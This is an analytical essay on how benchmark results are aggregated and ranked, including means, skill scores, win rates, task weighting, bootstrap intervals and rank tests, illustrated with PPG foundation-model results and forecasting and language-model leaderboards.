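Chronos-2 is second among tuned models but last in the published average, which weights frozen and tuned results equally. If tuned results counted for 52%, Chronos-2 would pass MOMENT-PPG, and at 64% it would also pass GPT-PPG. Someone who plans to tune the backbone has no reason to count the frozen results, and someone who can train only a head has no reason to count the tuned ones.

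The family averages also pool model sizes. GPT-PPG's largest model averages 68.5% after tuning, while the two smaller ones average 75.5% and 75.2%. Leaving out the largest raises the family's average to 75.4%, almost equal to Chronos-2's. A hospital would install only one size, so comparing individual configurations would be more useful. The best tuned averages are 78.8% for MOMENT, 76.6% for Chronos-2, 75.5% for GPT-PPG and 73.0% for MOMENT-PPG. Taking each family's best result slightly favours the families with three sizes over Chronos-2, which has only two.

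### Why ratios need a geometric mean

Dividing each error by a baseline model's error on the same task removes the units. The obvious next step is to take the arithmetic mean of these ratios:

R = (1/T) Σ E_t / B_t

where E_t is the model's error on task t, B_t is the baseline's error and T is the number of tasks.

Suppose model A's error is twice model B's on one task and half of model B's on another. The ratios of A's error to B's are 2 and 1/2, which average 1.25, so A seems 25% worse than B. The ratios of B's error to A's are 1/2 and 2, which also average 1.25, so B seems 25% worse than A as well.

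The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the T ratios and takes the T-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

G = exp[ (1/T) Σ ln(E_t / B_t) ]

For ratios of 2 and 1/2, G is 1 whichever model is the baseline. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for averaging normalised results in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), after seeing many published benchmarks use the arithmetic mean.

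The PPG benchmark has an almost perfect real example. The table gives heart-rate errors, in beats per minute, for the smallest Chronos-2 and GPT-PPG models after tuning.

| | Chronos-2 | GPT-PPG | Chronos-2 ÷ GPT-PPG | GPT-PPG ÷ Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care recordings | 2.98 | 1.97 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| Phone-camera recordings | 5.66 | 8.56 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.32 | 5.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
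| Geometric mean | 4.11 | 4.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios makes each model look 9% worse than the other, while the geometric mean gives a tie. We can also take the arithmetic mean of the errors directly here, because both are in beats per minute. For someone with equal numbers of both kinds of recording, Chronos-2's expected error is 18% lower.

The geometric mean measures proportional change, so reducing an error from 20 to 10 beats per minute counts the same as reducing it from 2 to 1, even though the larger reduction may matter far more to a patient. When the tasks share a unit and the absolute size of the error matters, an arithmetic mean of the errors is often better.

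The two means can also produce different rankings when the scores are ordinary. Rofin and colleagues used each mean to rank 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The top seven were the same under both means, but the Kendall correlation between the full rankings was only 0.56.

### The skill score

Forecasting researchers often turn the geometric mean into a skill score, which is the average proportional reduction in error from a fixed baseline. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use it to summarise 100 forecasting tasks. Their baseline, Seasonal Naive, predicts that each value will repeat the one from the previous season. The formula is

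S = 1 − exp[ (1/T) Σ ln clip(E_t / B_t) ]

The clip function replaces ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. This limits the effect of extreme results and keeps an error of zero from making the logarithm infinite. A perfect model would score 1 without clipping. A model equal to the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Simple signal-processing rules can serve as the baseline on four PPG tasks. Two use the beat-timing rule for heart rate. The other two use a rule for breathing rate that isolates the slow drift in the signal and takes its strongest frequency. The table compares the smallest models after tuning, using figures newly calculated from the published errors.

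| Model | Skill score | Mean error ratio to the rules | Mean error ratio to MOMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-PPG | 59.6% | 0.423 | 0.758 |
| GPT-PPG | 55.7% | 0.474 | 0.828 |
| Chronos-2 | 54.9% | 0.469 | 0.832 |
| MOMENT | 45.4% | 0.566 | 1.000 |

The last two columns are arithmetic means of ratios, and lower is better. Chronos-2 is ahead of GPT-PPG when the rules are the baseline but behind it when MOMENT is the baseline. The gap is tiny, but changing the baseline shouldn't reverse the order.

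Models rank in the same order on the skill score with either baseline, as long as no ratio reaches the clipping limits. Since ln(E/B) = ln E − ln B, changing the baseline shifts every model's average logarithm by the same amount.

The size of a skill score depends on the baseline. Chronos-2's skill score is 54.9% relative to the rules but 17% relative to MOMENT.

Shchur and colleagues also assign the baseline's error to runs that crash or time out, which gives the model a skill of zero on that task. A model that finishes with predictions much worse than the baseline's can therefore score lower than one that fails to finish, so the number of failed runs is also worth checking.

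### Standardised errors let the pool set the weights

For regression, Kataria and colleagues average z, the log error standardised over all 22 results on a task. Subtracting one model's average from another's removes the task mean μ and leaves

average difference = (1/T) Σ ln(E_A / E_B) / σ_t

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the log errors on task t. This is the logarithm behind a geometric mean, except that each task has a weight of 1/σ_t. The method therefore gives the most weight to tasks on which the models perform alike.

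Halving the error for heart rate in the intensive-care recordings above counts about as much as reducing the error for potassium in the intensive-care data by 2.4%, because each change is about one standard deviation. The 22 potassium errors range only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the heart-rate errors range from 1.5 to 10.6. Some of the variation in the potassium errors may come from rounding, because the published errors have only two decimal places.

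The weights also depend on which models are in the pool. On one dataset, the three frozen GPT-PPG models have diastolic pressure errors of 31 to 60 mmHg, while the other 19 errors are between 8.5 and 10.2 mmHg. Those three results raise σ from 0.043 to 0.54, so a 10% lower error improves a model's z on this task by only 0.2 instead of 2.5.

One family's failures can therefore determine how much a task counts when two other families are compared. This is why rerunning GPT-PPG's transfer tests could move Chronos-2 ahead of MOMENT without changing either model's predictions.

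Means with fixed weights don't have this problem. When Rofin and colleagues added systems one by one to two language leaderboards, the existing systems never changed order under the arithmetic or geometric mean. A benchmark that needs standardised errors can get the same stability by calculating μ and σ once from a fixed set of reference models.

### How often each kind of task counts

Weighting every evaluation equally gives more influence to the targets with the most datasets. Blood pressure accounts for 14 of the 45 PPG regression evaluations, or 31% of the average. Kataria and colleagues also group the evaluations into 19 targets, such as heart rate and sodium, and publish each family's average error for every target. If every target is weighted equally, the two blood-pressure targets account for 11% of the average.

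The next table shows the effect on tuned models. It gives each family's average reduction in error relative to MOMENT, newly calculated as a geometric mean over the same 19 target averages.

| Family | Targets weighted by number of evaluations | Targets weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-PPG | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| MOMENT-PPG | 7.6% | 1.8% |

MOMENT does badly on vital signs and blood pressure, which make up 27 of the 45 evaluations but only 6 of the 19 targets. It does better on blood chemistry and cholesterol. Weighting the targets equally nearly removes MOMENT's disadvantage against MOMENT-PPG and reverses the order of Chronos-2 and GPT-PPG, although those two are close under both weightings.

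Neither weighting is correct for everyone. A clinic could weight each measurement by how often it needs it and how serious an error would be. If nobody can state such weights, reporting the result under several reasonable weightings at least shows which conclusions depend on the choice. For grouped tasks, Rofin and colleagues offer a simple option: give each task in a group of n a weight of 1/n.

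Closely related tasks also add less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. If two scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times the variance of one score. With r = 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance, compared with 50% for uncorrelated scores. Shchur and colleagues avoid testing the same dataset at several forecast lengths because the resulting tasks would be correlated.

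Systolic and diastolic pressure come from the same recordings, but a model that predicts one well doesn't always predict the other well. On the large cuff dataset, the two errors have a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 tuned configurations, so counting both readings is close to double counting. On a smartwatch dataset, the correlation is −0.78, and counting only one reading would hide this trade-off.

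### Task difficulty counted as instability

Averaging causes another problem on the benchmark's Variance axis. For classification, Kataria and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a family's scores by the mean score, and treat a lower value as better. MOMENT's value is 15.25% and Chronos-2's is 20.24%, so MOMENT looks more stable.

Much of this spread comes from differences between tasks, which account for 69% of MOMENT's variance. For example, MOMENT averages 89% on identification and 60% on AF detection in the Simband data. Measuring its spread around each task's own average would reduce it from 15.25% to 8.5%. The regression version avoids the problem because it standardises errors within each task first.

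Tuning the backbone raises Chronos-2's identification accuracy. This rise accounts for 62% of the model's variance and most of its tuning gain, so it counts against Chronos-2 on the Variance axis and in its favour on the Tuning Gain axis.

It is more useful to measure how much performance on the same task varies with model size. Among tuned models, the standard deviation between sizes is typically 2.4 points for Chronos-2 and 3.0 for MOMENT. With only two or three sizes per family, this difference is too small to establish that either family varies less with size.

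### Radar charts

Kataria and colleagues also draw their seven axes as radar charts, with one spoke per axis and a polygon for each family. In the regression chart, they rescale each axis by

r = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The best of the four families is always at the edge and the worst at the centre, even when their scores are close. For example, regression tuning gains of 11%, 5%, 4% and 2% become scaled values of 1, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.

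One poor result can also hide the differences between the others. On cross-dataset transfer, GPT-PPG scores 0 on the chart because of its failures, while MOMENT-PPG scores 1, MOMENT 0.91 and Chronos-2 0.89. If GPT-PPG were left out, Chronos-2 would fall to 0, even though the underlying transfer scores would be the same.

The axes also overlap. Frozen results contribute to five of the seven: average performance, feature quality, tuning gain, variance and scalability. A family with poor frozen results can therefore look weak on several axes for that one reason, and treating the axes as separate evidence would count the weakness more than once.

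Comparing the areas of the polygons doesn't help, because the area depends on the order of the axes. It is proportional to

r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₇r₁

A model that scores 1 on three neighbouring axes and 0 on the rest has two nonzero products. Reordering the axes so that no two of those three are neighbours reduces its area to zero. A table of the original values avoids these distortions and takes no more space.

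### Choosing between a mean, a median and a table

Averages are still useful because they keep the size of differences, which a count of wins discards. In an average, Chronos-2's large gain on identification counts more than a half-point change elsewhere. A mean is the right summary when the scores share a meaningful unit, the weights match the intended use, and gains on one task can make up for losses on another. A geometric mean suits proportional changes in error.

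A median describes the middle task and limits the influence of extreme ones. Chronos-2's median tuning gain for classification is 13%, but its mean is 37% because identification inflates it. The median suits someone who wants to know the typical gain on a task.

Median gain and average standardised error can rank models differently. Kataria and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a transformer with seven alternatives and compared the frozen features on 16 tasks. To combine classification with regression, they used log(1 − F1) and log MAE as the errors and standardised them. Global convolution, which mixes information across the whole recording, had the largest median gain over the original network, 9.0%, but came fifth on average standardised error, with −0.33. Local convolution, which mixes only nearby pieces, came first on average error, with −0.43, and had a median gain of 6.3%.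 The average errors varied by about 0.15 between training runs, so their order is uncertain.

A median across tasks can hide large errors on some of them. Across the ten regression tests on unseen datasets, GPT-PPG's error is 1.4 times Chronos-2's by the median ratio, 2.8 by the geometric mean and 6.1 by the arithmetic mean. These averages differ so much because the two models' errors are within 11% of each other on five tests, while GPT-PPG's is between 6 and 30 times as large on four others. Someone deciding whether to use the model in a hospital needs the result of each test.

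## Win scores, win rates and their uncertainty

Counting wins avoids having to put tasks on a common scale. A model's win score counts only its first places, with ties split. The average win rate counts every comparison. It is the probability that a model beats another model chosen at random on a task chosen at random, with a tie worth half a win. With M models and R tasks, each model takes part in R(M − 1) comparisons, so

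win rate = (comparisons won + ½ × comparisons tied) / (R(M − 1))

Kataria and colleagues report win scores for the PPG tasks, and Shchur and colleagues report win rates for the 100 forecasting tasks in fev-bench.

Both measures compare blood-pressure errors only with other blood-pressure errors, so units don't matter. They also keep one extreme result from dominating the summary. GPT-PPG's huge sodium error on an unseen dataset, for example, counts as a single last place.

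### Win rates are rescaled average ranks

Ranking models by win rate always gives the same order as ranking them by average rank. In the proof by Shchur and colleagues, L models have a lower error than the model of interest on some task, and T models tie with it. If tied models share the average of their places, the model's rank is

rank = 1 + L + T/2

The model beats the other M − 1 − L − T models and gets half a win for each tie. Its wins on the task are therefore

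M − 1 − L − T + T/2 = (M − 1) − (rank − 1)

Dividing by M − 1 and averaging over tasks gives

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

A model that always comes first has a win rate of 1, and one that always comes last has a win rate of 0.

Bradley–Terry scores, which many chatbot leaderboards publish as Elo ratings, give the same order. They assign each model a strength θ and assume model j beats model k with probability 1 / (1 + exp(θ_k − θ_j)). The best-fitting strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A stronger model has a better chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins. Shchur and colleagues' proof requires every model to run on every task. If models face different opponents, the two rankings can differ because Bradley–Terry scores account for opponents' strength.

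Win scores can give a very different order. The table compares six of the 11 PPG configurations on the six classification tasks after full-model tuning. The ranks and win rates are newly calculated from the published scores.

| Configuration | Win score | Average rank | Win rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, 40M | 1 | 3.8 | 71.7% | 78.8% |
| Chronos-2, 120M | 2 | 3.8 | 71.7% | 76.6% |
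| MOMENT, 385M | 0 | 4.1 | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| MOMENT, 125M | 2 | 4.7 | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-PPG, 85M | 0 | 5.5 | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| MOMENT-PPG, 385M | 1 | 6.3 | 47.5% | 73.0% |

The largest MOMENT model never comes first but has a higher win rate than the 125M version, which comes first on two tasks. The 125M version also comes tenth out of 11 on both AF datasets, but tenth and second place count the same in a win score.

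### What a win hides

Neither measure records the size of a win. In the first stage of the PPG benchmark, Moirai-2's only win is on glucose, where its error is 34.87 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 34.91 for both TimesFM and a small network trained from scratch. The published standard deviation is 0.45, more than ten times the winning margin. PulsePPG's result on heart rate during daily activities also counts as one win, although the margin is relatively much larger: its error is 5.91 beats per minute and the next best is 7.94.

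On 11 of the 23 first-stage evaluations, the margin between first and second place is smaller than one standard error of a typical score, and two more evaluations are ties. All 5.5 wins of the traditional methods come from these 13 evaluations. They are good evidence that traditional methods can match foundation models on those tasks, but not that traditional methods are better. PulsePPG's wins are more convincing, since at least seven of its eight are by about two standard errors or more.

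Rounding can also decide a win. GPT-PPG (85M) has its only win on potassium, where it ties for first with a traditional method at an error of 0.46, and six other models have an error of 0.47.

Win rates also hide large errors. On fev-bench, the statistical method AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate (33.0%) than LightGBM (31.8%), which uses decision trees. But AutoETS has a skill score of −26.8%, against 21.0% for LightGBM, so its typical error is about 60% larger.

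### How other models change the count

PulsePPG wins 8 of the 23 first-stage evaluations. Kataria and colleagues also total the wins by model type, and leaving out PulsePPG reverses the result. In the second column below, each PulsePPG win goes to the next-best entry.

| Type of model | All entries | Without PulsePPG |
|---|---|---|
| PPG specialists | 10 | 3.5 |
| Generalists | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| Traditional methods | 5.5 | 7.3 |

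The specialists' lead therefore comes from one strong model and says little about the other specialists.

The entries also differ in how many models they include. GPT-PPG has two sizes, MOMENT and Chronos-2 have one each, and the traditional entry has eight methods. The traditional entry's 5.5 wins came from a convolutional network (2), ridge regression (2) and a recurrent network (1.5), each of which won less often than Chronos-2 (3.5).

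A model family can lose the lead when its developer enters several similar models. Suppose model A wins six tasks and model B wins four. A's developer then enters a near-copy of A, which slightly outperforms A on three of those six tasks. A and its copy now have three wins each, so B leads with four, although A still beats B on six of the ten tasks.

With win rates, adding a slightly worse copy of a model can instead raise the original's rank. Suppose A again beats B on six tasks and loses on four, and a copy of B always finishes just below B. The order is then A, B, copy on six tasks and B, copy, A on the other four. A's win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%, putting B ahead of A, because B beats its copy on every task.

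Both examples violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two models should depend only on how those two compare on each task, not on which other models take part. Real results violate it too. In the table of win rates, the smallest MOMENT model and the larger Chronos-2 model tie at 71.7%. Leaving out the largest MOMENT-PPG model puts the smallest MOMENT model ahead, 72.2% to 70.4%, while leaving out the largest MOMENT model puts Chronos-2 ahead, 75.9% to 72.2%.

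In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues found the same problem with language models. They ranked 15 models by accuracy, speed and output length on world history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Claude 3 Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2. Llama 2 was the least accurate model but was faster than Claude, so Claude dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 did not, and their overall order flipped. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

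One way to satisfy the principle is to compare models two at a time and prefer whichever does better on more criteria. But these preferences can form a circle. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid both problems while meeting a few other basic requirements.

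The win score is the plurality rule from voting theory, and the win rate gives the same order as the Borda count. When Rofin and colleagues added systems to GLUE one by one, new entries changed the existing order about eight times per run under the Borda count and five times under plurality. Plurality gives a score of zero to any system that never comes first, and it left 25 of the 30 systems tied, so its lower figure is not much of an advantage.

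On fev-bench, leaving out the model Moirai-2.0 raised Chronos-Bolt's win rate from 67.0% to 68.1%. Chronos-Bolt's skill score stayed at 38.9%, because a model's skill score depends only on its own results and the baseline's. Moirai-2.0 had trained on data from 28 of the 100 tasks, and the benchmark replaced its results on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. The two models therefore tie on those 28 tasks, which partly explains why their win rates are so close.

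### How easily a developer can rig a ranking

A developer can also move up a leaderboard by training a model on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and doesn't change the scores on others. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

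| Ranking rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. Win rates are the hardest to rig because a perfect score counts no more than any other first place. With a mean, a model can make up for small deficits on all other tasks by raising a few scores from 30% to 100%.

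This advantage is much less clear for models that are already strong, and their developers may have the most to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on at most five tasks would put 0.49% of the 4,507 models in first place under win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The analysis doesn't cover win scores, but the PPG results suggest that they can be easy to rig. A model with no wins could take the lead by training on five of the 23 test sets and coming first on all of them. If it took four wins from PulsePPG and one from the traditional methods, it would have five wins, compared with 4.5 for the traditional methods and four for PulsePPG.

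A rule that resists cheating may still have other faults. HELM, a widely used suite for testing language models, originally ranked them by win rate because its tasks use different metrics. One of its leaderboards switched to mean scores in 2025 because win rates depended on which models were compared and on small differences in scores.

### Wins with frozen and tuned backbones

Tuning the backbone changes which family wins the most tasks. Kataria and colleagues report these win scores for the second stage, where all 11 configurations compete and the wins of each family's sizes are added together.

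| Family | Sizes | Classification, frozen | Classification, tuned | Regression, frozen | Regression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Chronos-2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10.33 | 14.25 |
| GPT-PPG | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6.17 | 7.25 |
| MOMENT-PPG | 3 | 0 | 1 | 18.5 | 15.5 |

With frozen features, GPT-PPG has two classification wins, both from its 85M model on the AF datasets. Tuning improved that model slightly on both datasets, but other models improved more, so GPT-PPG has no classification wins after tuning.

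Chronos-2 goes from no classification wins to two after tuning, but both wins are narrow. It leads by 0.9 points on Simband and 0.3 points on mental workload, with standard errors of about 4 and 2 points. Only two of the six tuned classification tasks have a clear winning family. MOMENT leads the next family by more than 7 points on both activity recognition and identification.

In regression, MOMENT-PPG has the most wins after tuning, but it was tested in three sizes and Chronos-2 in only two. Chronos-2 averages more wins per size, 7.1 to MOMENT-PPG's 5.2. This average is only a rough correction, because sizes of the same family also compete with each other for wins. Comparing one size per family, chosen on validation data, would be fairer.

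The larger Chronos-2 model alone has 10 regression wins, more than any other configuration, and all are on vital signs and blood pressure. It wins none of the 18 evaluations of laboratory values, cholesterol and heart measurements, so its total would mislead someone who wanted to estimate blood chemistry.

### Wins on tasks without signal

A model can win a task even when no model has learned anything from it. In Kataria and colleagues' random-weights control, linear probes found no signal in any frozen model on 30 of the 45 regression tasks, though full-model tuning might find some.

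If a recording contains no information about the target, the best strategy is to predict the same value for everyone. The constant with the lowest mean absolute error is the median of the true values, so the winning model may be the one whose predictions happened to be closest to the test group's median.

MOMENT's results suggest that this happens. After tuning, its three sizes all have a sodium error of 3.63 in the public intensive-care data and a potassium error of 0.45 in the hospital collection. Networks with 40 to 385 million weights would rarely have such similar errors unless they made nearly the same predictions, and the most likely shared prediction is a constant. MOMENT still gets a full win on each task, split between its three sizes.

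Chance can account for much of a family's win total. If 30 winners were chosen at random from the 11 configurations, a family with three sizes would average 8.2 wins, with a standard deviation of 2.4. MOMENT has 8 regression wins in all, and GPT-PPG has 7.25.

In their experiments with alternatives to attention, Kataria and colleagues counted wins only on regression tasks where the best model reached an R² above 0.2 on validation data, which left ten tasks. The same rule would improve the main win scores. The excluded tasks should still appear in the results, because it is useful to know that no model could do them.

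### Measuring uncertainty in the test sample

A different sample of patients could change who wins a task. The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the test data. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, apply it to averages over many tasks:

1. For each task, draw as many test examples as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some examples appear several times and others not at all.
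2. Score both models on the same drawn examples, average over the tasks and record the difference.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% interval.

Ranking all the models in each repetition also gives an interval for each model's rank and shows how often each model comes first. If one patient contributes many recordings, the first step should draw whole patients. Drawing single recordings would treat 100 similar recordings from one person as 100 independent pieces of evidence, which would make the interval too narrow.

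Using the same examples for both models matters because they often fail on the same difficult ones. If the two averages have standard errors s_A and s_B and a correlation of ρ, then

standard error of the difference = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)

With equal standard errors and ρ = 0.5, the result is about 70% of what it would be for unrelated scores.

A difference can be statistically significant even if the two models' 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the two scores are independent and each has a standard error of s. Each interval extends 1.96s on either side of its score, so the intervals overlap unless the scores are more than 3.92s apart. But the difference has a standard error of 1.41s, so a gap of 2.77s is enough for significance at the 5% level.

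Kataria and colleagues call two configurations tied if their 95% intervals overlap, which misses some real differences. On identification, the tuned MOMENT (125M) scores 92.4% (95% interval 89.5% to 95.4%) and GPT-PPG (85M) scores 88.1% (85.8% to 90.5%). These intervals overlap, but the difference of 4.3 points has an interval from 0.6 to 8.0, even if we ignore any correlation between the models. An interval for the difference itself is better, but if a chart can show only separate intervals, Longjohn and colleagues recommend 83.4% intervals, which just touch at about the point where the difference becomes significant.

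An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal. Longjohn and colleagues give an invented example in which model B is truly better on one task with only 200 questions, but the bootstrap interval includes zero. They then use a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior beliefs, and correctly find that B is better. But their priors already favored B, with a success rate of about 52.5% compared with 50% for A. The example therefore shows how much a prior can contribute, but it doesn't show that Bayesian methods find differences that the bootstrap misses.

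The PPG benchmark reports Chronos-2's score on Simband as 69.66 ± 3.78 in two places, describing the 3.78 as a standard deviation in one and as a bootstrap standard error from 1,000 resamples of the test set in the other. It is probably a bootstrap standard error in both places, so the 0.45 on glucose probably is too.

### Training runs and the choice of tasks

Resampling the test data leaves the trained models unchanged, so it can't measure how much a score would vary if the developers trained again with a different random seed. Someone deciding whether to install a particular trained model may not need to know this, but showing that one architecture or pretraining method is better requires repeated training runs.

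Kataria and colleagues provide such evidence by comparing two attention designs with seven alternatives. They pretrained each of the nine designs three times, and the two attention designs had the worst average scores across the 16 tasks in all three rounds. Nine designs form 36 possible pairs, so if design made no difference, the chance of this would be (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. The result is convincing for those tasks, but it doesn't show how the designs would rank on others.

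To measure the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks with replacement from the 100 in fev-bench, recalculate the results for each pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times. Chronos-2 clearly beats every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are second and third, with win rates of 83.3% and 79.6%, but their order could change with another set of tasks.

In the first stage of the PPG benchmark, the specialists lead the generalists by 10 wins to 7.5. If the 23 evaluations were independent, this 2.5-win lead would have a standard error of about 4. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because some evaluations use the same recordings. Resampling should keep such evaluations together, for instance by drawing the upper and lower blood-pressure readings as a pair.

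With few tasks, wins alone can rarely show that one model is better. If two models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any task. Winning five of six tasks then gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22, and only winning all six brings it below 0.05. With 45 independent tasks, a model would have to win at least 30 to get below 0.05.

### Significance tests based on ranks

Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) made rank tests common in machine learning. A researcher first uses the Friedman test to check whether the models' average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares each pair. It counts a difference in average rank as significant if it exceeds

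q √(M(M + 1) / (6R))

where q depends on the number of models and the significance level.

For the 11 PPG configurations and six classification tasks, the Nemenyi test's q is 3.22 at the 5% level, so two average ranks must differ by at least 6.2 to be significantly different. The best and worst average ranks, 3.8 and 9.4, differ by only 5.6, so the test can't separate any two configurations, even though some differ by more than 30 points on identification. Shchur and colleagues point out that the test is often conservative and doesn't measure the size of a difference, and they prefer intervals for win rates.

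Alessio Benavoli and colleagues raised the more basic objection in 2016 that average ranks depend on which other models are included. A and B can therefore differ significantly in one pool and not in another, even though their own results haven't changed. They recommend tests that use only the two models' results. The sign test counts how many tasks each model wins, as in the calculation for six tasks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences, so these must be comparable across tasks.

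Testing many pairs creates false positives. Eleven configurations form 55 pairs, and if all the configurations were equally good, about three pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0009 for 55 pairs. Choosing a few comparisons in advance allows a less strict threshold.

### A reporting format

A comparison of two models should report wins, the size of the differences and each source of uncertainty. The example below uses the published PPG classification scores, and positive differences favour MOMENT. The interval for the test sample treats the two models' errors as independent, so it is probably too wide. The interval for the choice of tasks comes from the spread of the six differences.

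| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Models and setting | MOMENT (40M) and Chronos-2 (120M), full-model tuning |
| How they were chosen | Best test average in each family, which flatters both |
| Tasks won | 3 each |
| Mean difference | +2.2 points |
| 95% interval, test sample | −1.3 to +5.7 points |
| 95% interval, choice of tasks | −3.8 to +8.2 points |
| Variation between training runs | Not measured |
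| Largest differences | +9.3 on activity, −5.3 on AF in the Simband data |
| Tasks with little sign of skill | Mental workload and mental stress, where neither model is more than 3 points above a constant answer |
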